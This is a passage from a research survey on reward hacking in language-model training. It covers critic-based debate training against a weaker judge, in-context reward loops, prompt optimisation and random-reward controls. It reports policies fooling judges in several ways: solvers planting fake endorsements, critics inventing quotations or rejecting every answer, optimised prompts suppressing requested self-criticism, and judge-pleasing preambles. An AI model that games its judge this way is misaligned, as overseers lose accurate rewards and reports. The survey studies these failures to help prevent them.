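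The researchers then trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. High variance was not enough either. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score did not rise to match. The theorem does not apply directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores, but the researchers report that their conclusions also held in experiments with it.

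In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. No version of ranking accuracy they tried correlated above 0.4 with the true improvement, and some correlations were negative. They argue that accuracy counts every error equally, though many are harmless. An overrated answer has little effect if the policy almost never writes it, or if its score is still below the policy's current average.

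Some reward errors can help. In a simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre but more common one 0.8, and all others −1. A policy trained on these true values first settled on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the reward wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

Shang and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, either reward usually worked.

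## Adding a critic to help a weaker judge

Wang's judges had to find the mistakes in each solution without help, and the policies fooled all of them to some degree. A developer can help a judge without changing it by letting it read an opponent's criticism of the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of training, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue, a judge picks the winner, and both train to win. The hope is that a judge can confirm a mistake that someone points out, even if it would not have found it alone.

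*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, which helped judges pick the right answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked instead whether debate produces a better policy. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model provides the reward.

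### One policy in two roles

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half were used for training and half for validation. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one, a case that Wang's twelve pairings barely covered.

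Kenton and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Solution alone | The judge reads the problem and the solution |
| Solution and critique | The judge also reads a critic's objections |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | The judge also reads the solver's reply |
| Correct answers | A program compares the final answer with the answer key |

The design with correct answers shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge. In the other three, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

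The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution each get seven favourable verdicts out of eight when the judge reads them without a critique. Both receive a reward of 0.875, so training can't favour the correct one. Now suppose the judge also reads a critique of each solution. One critique exposes the error in the incorrect solution, which keeps only two favourable verdicts. The other makes an unfounded objection to the correct solution and reduces its count to six. The incorrect solution's reward is now 0.25 and the correct solution's is 0.75, so training favours the correct one.

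The same weights serve as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. In either role, the policy first reasons privately, and the judge sees only the text that follows. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random. The policy writes any earlier turns once and the chosen turn several times, and the exchange continues from each version until the judge gives a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update, so when the exchange has a single critique, about half of each batch trains the policy to write solutions and half trains it to write critiques.

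The critic's default prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and report only errors that change the answer, but the critic received a reward for every rejection. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

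MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

The table shows three invented judges, each with 75 correct and 25 wrong answers to assess.

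| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 5 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Fooled by the solver | 74 | 20 | 79% | 0.34 |
| Fooled by the critic | 30 | 0 | 55% | 0.38 |

The judge fooled by the solver is still right 79 per cent of the time, mainly because most answers are correct, but its MCC has fallen by more than half. The judge fooled by the critic has a false-positive rate of zero, which on its own would look like perfect resistance to hacking. Both problems show up in the MCC. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that raw accuracy can hide the direction of a judge's mistakes, so they scored their judges with a measure that weighs correct and incorrect verdicts equally.

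Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC over training. The usual criterion is a rising score without rising quality, and the two can give different results. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes may become subtler, which could lower the MCC even if the policy has not learned to exploit the judge.

### The peak and what came after it

When the judge saw only the solution, all the signs of hacking appeared together: the judge's MCC fell steadily, the reward kept rising, and accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

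| Design | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solution alone | 0.726 |
| Solution and critique | 0.747 |
| Correct answers | 0.773 |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, and correct answers raised it by 4.7. Before rounding, the share of the gap that the critic recovered is

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than the difference in accuracy because the figure for correct answers comes from a single run. The percentage would be 37 per cent if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57 per cent if one point lower. The other two figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that the critic gives the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

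They consider whether the peak lasts more important than how high it is. A developer with an answer key can save the policy at intervals and keep the most accurate version. Without a key, the developer sees only the reward, which is highest at the end of a run that has gone wrong. Suppose one method peaks at 75 per cent accuracy and falls to 60, while another levels off at 73. A developer who can't tell when to stop does better with the second. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point using known answers to 1 per cent of their problems, but for open-ended research or a long summary there may be no known answers.

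The comparison may be flawed because the policy learned more slowly with a critic. To keep that training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solutions. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to start exploiting a judge's weaknesses, and the researchers report no run of the solution-alone design at the lower rate. But slower learning should delay the peak as well as the decline. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and held for the rest, so slower learning is probably not the whole explanation.

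### How the solver fooled the judge without a critic

Policies trained without a critic learned to add fake endorsements to their solutions, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained these endorsements by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent of the way through. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

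In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy's solution allowed any of letters 1 to 7 to remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has k + 1 possible places in the order or is already done, which makes k + 2 cases. Summing over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

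After giving a wrong answer, the policy added made-up remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge praised the logic. The real judge then repeated the policy's argument and accepted it.

Solutions trained against a critic did not show these habits late in training, although they still contained shortcuts and sometimes claims that the problem was faulty. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over wording, but this rarely swayed a majority of the judge's verdicts.

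Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy hacked the reward faster. Requiring short numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall quickly.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems. The gap between rewards on training and validation problems was large when the policy was rewarded for correct answers, and much smaller when the reward came from the judge. They suggest this is because the same tricks work on a judge whatever the problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. Training on a few problems where a judge is easy to fool could therefore lead a policy to fool it on every problem.

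### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To see whether a judge that can't solve the problems depends more on the debate, the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. When the judge saw only the solution, the policy now hacked it very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, training against the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as training against the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

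The arguments were poor. Critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and solvers replied with capital letters and accusations. The rebuttal still seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. Some of its benefit may again come from slower training, because with a rebuttal only about a third of each batch trains the opening solution.

Rebuttals look less useful in experiments without training. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that debate beats a one-sided argument only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic problems, a critic helps only when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals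 made no difference.

When Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so with reasonable accuracy. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change, so a better-informed critic would not necessarily help. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that even small errors in a judge's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy, and that opposing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones.

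The researchers told the solver to give convincing but wrong answers. It complied early on, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training on the reward overrode the instruction and raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, because a prompt is probably easier to override than a habit learned in training.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

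In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post about the paper, that accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions all earn zero reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

The researchers therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, not counting its private reasoning, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

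Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to the order of turns. The critic can adapt its objection to the solution, while the solver has to write a solution that survives any objection. They accept some dishonesty from the critic, which argues one side regardless of the facts as a defence lawyer does, because a developer would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

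The analogy works only if false objections fail more often than true ones, and the unlimited runs show that this isn't guaranteed. A word limit also restricts honest criticism, since explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players.

### An experiment in which critics fooled the judge

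A concurrent experiment, described on an online forum, had a similar design but a less reassuring result. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of the public MATH dataset. One version ended with a critique, and a longer one added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

The solver became more accurate with a critic than without one, although each design was run only once. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version, the judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

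Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. The Qwen policy could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions to them, which they think is why the experimenters weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own policy still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. If a solver makes few real mistakes, a critic can win mainly through rhetoric, which would fit this explanation.

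The word limit seems at least as important as having the last word. Critiques in the forum experiment could also run to 768 tokens, several times the length of a 150-word critique, and Kenton and colleagues' critics dominated in the same way when their critiques had no length limit. The last word can't explain the difference alone, because the critic also had it in Kenton and colleagues' main design. The two experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, so only a run that varied one of these factors at a time could settle the matter.

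The forum result also shows that a judge can get worse while the policy improves. This can happen if the critic lowers the scores of all solutions to a problem by a similar amount, which preserves their ranking. Falling agreement with the answer key therefore suggests a problem with the judge but doesn't prove that the policy has got worse.

### Whether the critic has to train too

Training the critic along with the solver takes more compute and is less stable than keeping the critic fixed. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, designs with a fixed critic did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *RLAC* that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones for factual writing and for code.

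The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found no such advantage. It imitated training by sampling 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some designs, 20 rebuttals to each critique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them all, and a smaller open-weight model judged them. A fully optimised critic picks the critique that lowers the judge's score most, and the solver picks the solution that does best against it:

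chosen solution = the one with the highest value of (lowest judge's score over all critiques)

Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after three different critiques, and a correct one scores 0.6 each time. If the critique is chosen at random, both have an expected score of 0.6. After the strongest critique, the wrong solution scores 0.1, so the solver favors the correct one.

The main tests used 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reduced this problem, but choosing the strongest critiques did not measurably help further. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs.

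The conflict may arise because the experiments optimised the solver to different degrees. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only find tricks the model already produces, whereas thousands of training updates could teach a solver to defeat a particular critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a trained critic might become useful only under stronger optimisation, and that it had too few samples to detect a small benefit.

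### Beyond competition mathematics

Other researchers can't repeat the Google DeepMind experiment exactly, because its problems and training algorithm are proprietary. The policy and the judge also come from the same model family, so they probably miss some of the same errors. A critic that missed those errors too might make debate look worse than it would with models from different families. But sharing a model family may also make it easier for the critic to phrase its objections in terms the judge accepts.

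The score covers only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning counts as correct if its answer is right. This also makes the judge's task harder, because even after the critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer is wrong.

In subjects where the judge can't check an argument line by line, a persuasive falsehood may be harder to reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this without training in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. The human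 result is encouraging for debate, but Kenton and colleagues' method uses a model as the judge.

For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring quality with a stronger model that is not used in training. Liu and colleagues used such a model as their gold judge, and their policies learned to mislead it even though they never trained against it.

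## Rounds that change the prompt and leave the weights alone

A loop that changes the policy's prompt but not its weights takes much less compute than training. The policy answers a question and receives a numerical score. In the next round, it reads the question again with all its earlier answers and their scores. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning because any improvement has to come from the context, the text the policy reads before it answers.

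Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that language models do learn from the scores in this way. One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which the policy must make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number once. GPT-4.1 was both policy and judge, as in self-rewarding training but without weight updates. As judge, it gave each step 3 points if the remaining numbers could surely make 24, 1 point if they probably could, and 0 if they could not.

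### Three rounds of the Game of 24

The paper prints a prompt that contains three attempts with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The points for each step are in brackets.

| Round | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 (3) | 13 − 6 = 7 (0) | 9 × 7 = 63 (0) | 3 |
| 2 | 10 + 4 = 14 (0) | 14 + 9 = 23 (0) | 23 + 13 = 36 (0) | 0 |
| 3 | 9 + 10 = 19 (3) | 19 − 13 = 6 (3) | 6 + 4 = 10 (0) | 6 |

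In round 1, the prompt contains only the task and some solved examples. Round 2 adds the first attempt and its points, and round 3 adds the second attempt and its points. A fourth prompt would contain all three attempts, and the points in the last row indicate that only the final step was wrong. That step added 6 and 4 instead of multiplying them to get 24.

Each prompt also includes an instruction. In the more successful version, the instruction alternates between asking for a completely different answer and asking for a higher-scoring one that builds on the earlier attempts. In the other version, the policy chooses between the two.

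### Separating the scores from the extra attempts

A policy will solve more problems in 50 attempts than in one, even if it learns nothing. Song and colleagues therefore compared their loop with best-of-n sampling, where the attempts are independent. They also compared it with Self-Refine and Reflexion, which give feedback in words. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and revises it, while in Reflexion it writes a reflection on what went wrong.

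| Task | Source of the score | Scores in the prompt | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, problems solved | GPT-4.1 itself | 90% | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| ScienceWorld, points out of 100 | The simulated environment | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| Unseen abstracts, recall | The real abstract | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A Game of 24 problem counted as solved if any attempt so far was right, so the number of attempts alone can't explain the lead over best-of-n. ScienceWorld is a text game with 30 kinds of science experiment. In the third task, the policy saw only the title of a paper published after its training data ended and tried to reproduce the abstract. Recall measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the answer. Song and colleagues regard the gain in recall as evidence that the model learned from the score, since it could not have memorised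 the abstracts. However, adding text never lowers recall, so longer answers may explain part of the gain.

The loop also did well at creative writing, where GPT-4.1 scored each passage for coherence. In a separate evaluation, a model judge chose the loop's passages over Reflexion's in 59 per cent of comparisons and over best-of-n's in 94 per cent. Both judges were models, so the passages may have improved mainly in their appeal to such judges.

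Song and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the scores mattered. Performance dropped when they set every score to zero. It was also clearly worse when the policy saw its earlier answers without scores and had to write something different each time. Setting the scores to zero is the cleaner test because the other control also changed the instruction. The paper shows both results only as curves, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

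Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, altered the scores more systematically and reached a different conclusion. Their main policy was Qwen-3.5-9B, and the tasks were two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld. They gave the policy true scores, random scores, no scores, or flipped scores that gave the best attempt the worst mark. All four versions beat independent sampling, and their curves were close together. Even flipped scores lowered the results only slightly, and only on the programming problems.

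A second test gave six models the same five earlier attempts at each programming problem and varied only whether the scores were true, random or flipped. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over independent sampling. In another 133, the policy improved but did at least as well with random or flipped scores as with true ones. It did better with true scores than with either alternative in only the remaining 14.

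This count probably understates the effect of the scores. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, the true scores would come first by chance in about a third of the 147 combinations that improved. They came first in about a tenth, which suggests that ties were common. A problem that the policy solves equally often in every version can't reveal an effect of the scores.

The evidence on copying is more direct. Kwon and colleagues put ten earlier programs in the prompt and counted how often the policy's new program had the same structure as one of them.

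| What the prompt contains | New programs that match an earlier one |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 16.3% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 34.3% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 30.5% |
| Ten attempts, all scored zero | about 27% |
| Ten attempts with true scores and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |

True scores pushed the policy in the right direction, lowering the rate at which it repeated the worst attempt from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent and raising the rate for the best from 1.8 to 3.0 per cent. But the policy wrote that worst program only 0.7 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no earlier attempts, so showing it a bad answer with its bad score made it more likely to write that answer again. A GRPO update would instead make a below-average answer less likely. Position mattered more than the score, since moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised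 its rate to 13.2 per cent.

The earlier programs in the prompt did not have to work to be useful. Shuffling their lines or inserting a syntax error hardly changed the policy's average result on one set of programming problems, but replacing them with attempts at a different problem halved it. Attempts from a full run of the loop were no more useful than independent samples, so the policy was not building on its own progress from round to round.

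The two papers may disagree partly because their scores differed in detail. Song and colleagues' clearest result came from a task that scored every step, which shows where an attempt went wrong. Kwon and colleagues gave one score for a whole program. They also did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, which may use scores better. Neither paper varied score detail and model size separately.

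### A writer and a judge with the same history

The judge's prompt can also include the history of the loop, and an early experiment suggests that this distorts its scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long superseded, revise 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the model first judged the essay, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and then revised it. Human raters, three per version, scored every version by the same criteria without seeing the history.

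With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the judge and the human raters agreed that the improvement lasted. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

In one GPT-3.5 example, a student describes learning to lead a school choral speaking team. The first revision mostly rephrased sentences and added no new events, but the score for detail rose from 5 to 8. The second added two closing sentences about the importance of trust and inspiration, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

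Pan and colleagues added a second judge, the same model without the history, to test whether the model simply rated these essays higher than people did. With GPT-3.5, the second judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange. The researchers also varied whether the writer and judge saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge clearly overrated the essays, more so with three rounds than with one. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed, but with only 23 essays in each setting, this is weak evidence that it disappeared.

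Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the criteria in the same way. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Pan, Jones and colleagues, describes a different problem, in which a model causes harmful side effects while pursuing its objective, such as more toxic posts from an agent that seeks attention on Twitter. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that repeated reflection on earlier attempts can also lead models to game a task, without any change to their weights.

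### An optimiser that rewrites the instructions

In the loops described so far, the policy works on one question or essay at a time, and whatever it learns disappears with the context. Prompt optimisation is meant to produce lessons that apply to new questions. A second language model, the optimiser, rewrites the policy's system prompt, which contains the instructions the policy reads before every question. The program tests the new prompt and keeps it if the score improves.

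In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes months of running such loops on contract review and code assessment. In one loop, the policy had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser added an instruction to put a fixed preamble, full of terms the judge favoured, around every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the policy's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

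Optimising the judge's prompt caused similar problems. Wahi's code judge rated software from 1 to 5, and the optimiser tried to bring its ratings closer to human ratings. An early version of the optimiser replaced the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the program could not read, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. These 3s were closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the broken prompt.

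A later version of the judge exactly matched the reference ratings on 12 of the 15 software directories used for tuning (80 per cent), but on only 28 of all 54 directories (51.9 per cent). It therefore matched 16 of the 39 directories not used for tuning (41 per cent). Overfitting to the tuning set is the obvious explanation, but the labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers had rated the 15 tuning directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings had labelled the other 39.

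Over four rounds of rewording the criteria, agreement on the full set stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent, no better than the original 46.3. Agreement reached 51.9 per cent only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score.

A developer can detect this kind of overfitting by withholding some cases from the optimiser. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the optimiser and by 10.5 points on the 19 withheld. The similar rise is encouraging, although 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases.

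### Prompt optimisation compared with weight training

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimised Qwen3-30B-A3B against the same flawed rewards in two ways, by changing its prompt and by training its weights. In the prompt runs, the optimiser read ten answers with their rewards and proposed a new system prompt. If the new prompt did better on the same ten questions, it joined a pool of candidates that later rounds could start from.

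The experiments used three tasks. In one, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the policy earned the reward by choosing that answer. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if the user trusted AI uncritically. The third, Word Chain, is the most similar to the other experiments with learned judges. The policy had to connect two words through familiar phrases, then list reasons why each connection might be invalid. The judge read the whole answer, so admitting a weakness could lower the score.

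One optimised Word Chain prompt told the policy never to "express doubt about your own answer". With this prompt, 92 per cent of the answers left out or softened the requested criticism. The judge's reward was 0.63 out of 1. A stricter measure, which ignored the policy's commentary when judging the chain and rewarded genuine self-criticism, gave 0.24.

Weight training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the policy as prompt optimisation. It also exploited the rewards more fully, since on two of the three tasks no prompt matched its reward. The optimisers seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, so most prompt runs included an explicit request for them. Without that request, only one of nine runs on the sycophancy task and one of nine on Word Chain hacked in more than 60 per cent of the cases where hacking was possible.

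Once a policy hacked often, the cause was easier to find in an optimised prompt than in a trained policy's written reasoning. In Word Chain, the trained policies' reasoning mentioned the hack in about 1 per cent of the answers that used it. The corresponding figure for prompts was 93 per cent when the optimiser was looking for hacks and 32 per cent in the one run where it was not. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning, and they expect written reasoning to be about as revealing as a prompt for more complex hacks.

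A readable instruction is also easy to remove. When another model deleted the hacking instructions from the Word Chain prompts, the hacking rate fell from 47 to 25 per cent, and the stricter measure rose from 0.39 to 0.49. This worked mainly because the model was told which hack to look for. With a general definition of hacking instead, it lowered the rate only to 43 per cent, though on the other two tasks the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

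If a prompt run turns up a hack, the reward has a flaw that the policy might also learn to exploit in training. The policy would still have to discover the hack, and Lyu and colleagues found that which hacks emerge first depends on how often the starting policy already writes such answers. A developer can use a prompt run to find and fix the flaw before training.

A prompt run that finds no hack is much weaker evidence that training will be safe. Training may find a hack only after many hundreds of steps, as in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges. A prompt can also fail because the policy does not follow it, whereas weight training does not depend on the policy obeying a written instruction. In one version of the hint task, the optimised prompt told the policy to repeat an earlier answer, while the user's message told it not to rely on that answer. Deleting the user's instruction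 raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

Prompt runs also can't show how a habit spreads through the weights, because removing the prompt restores the starting model exactly. In OpenAI's models, by contrast, goblin references became more common even without the instructions under which OpenAI had rewarded them.

Biddulph and Carroll also used a prompt to study an already trained policy. They gave the optimiser the trained policy's answers and rewards, which raised the final Word Chain reward by 0.18 on average. The resulting prompt describes a high-scoring strategy, but the trained policy may have reached its answers differently.

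## Control runs and repeat studies that test whether a gain is real

Song and colleagues set every score in the prompt to zero to find out whether the scores mattered. Weight training has a similar control, in which the experimenter rewards answers by coin toss and leaves everything else unchanged. If the policy improves just as much, the judge is not the reason. A second control, which Zhou and Wang used, rewards correct answers and shows how much the same training achieves with perfect feedback. The random-reward run gives a floor and the answer-key run a ceiling. A judge's position between them is

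share of possible gain = (accuracy with judge − accuracy with random rewards) / (accuracy with answer key − accuracy with random rewards)

### Random rewards that raised accuracy

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards substantially changed the performance of one starting model, although one would expect such rewards to leave a policy about where it started. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

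| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answers | A common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers at random produced 74 per cent of the gain from rewarding them according to the answer key. Policies eventually improved by roughly 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of a reward, although the speed of improvement varied.

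Shao and colleagues then repeated the training with eight other models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The table shows how some of them solved MATH-500 before training, and what happened when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers.

| Starting model | Answers containing Python code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of random or wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
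| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | Gains, slower with random rewards |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Clear gain with wrong answers |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Little change or a loss |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | Little change |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | Little change or a loss |

The Qwen2.5-Math models often write a short program and then predict its output, because they cannot run it. This works well, and training the 7-billion-parameter model on random rewards raised its share of such answers to as much as 95.6 per cent. On average across the different rewards, 58 per cent of the model's improvement came from problems where it switched from prose to code.

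A prompt had a similar effect without training. When the researchers made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. In the opposite test, the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so the switch to code can't be the whole explanation.

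### How a coin toss can change a policy

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so random rewards make an answer more likely as often as less likely, and these changes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to GRPO's clipping rule.

Suppose the rule stops training from moving a token's probability any further once it has changed by a fifth. A token with a probability of 90 per cent can fall to 72 per cent before the rule applies, but it can't rise by a fifth because that would take it above 100 per cent. The rule therefore limits only the decreases, and on balance the token becomes more common. For a token with a probability of 1 per cent, the rule limits increases and decreases equally. This is how random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

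Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps. Individual runs still improved or worsened by chance, so other causes may contribute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's output is.

Later work disputes what the policy gained. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training leads Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. This is consistent with one of the original results, from a 2025 competition whose questions are newer than the models' training data. Rewarding answers that matched the answer key raised accuracy clearly more than the other rewards did, and those changed it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

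The starting figure of 49.4 per cent may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question how several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their untrained models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version with a better prompt. A follow-up post by the original researchers, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, like those in the paper, the prompt raised the score almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

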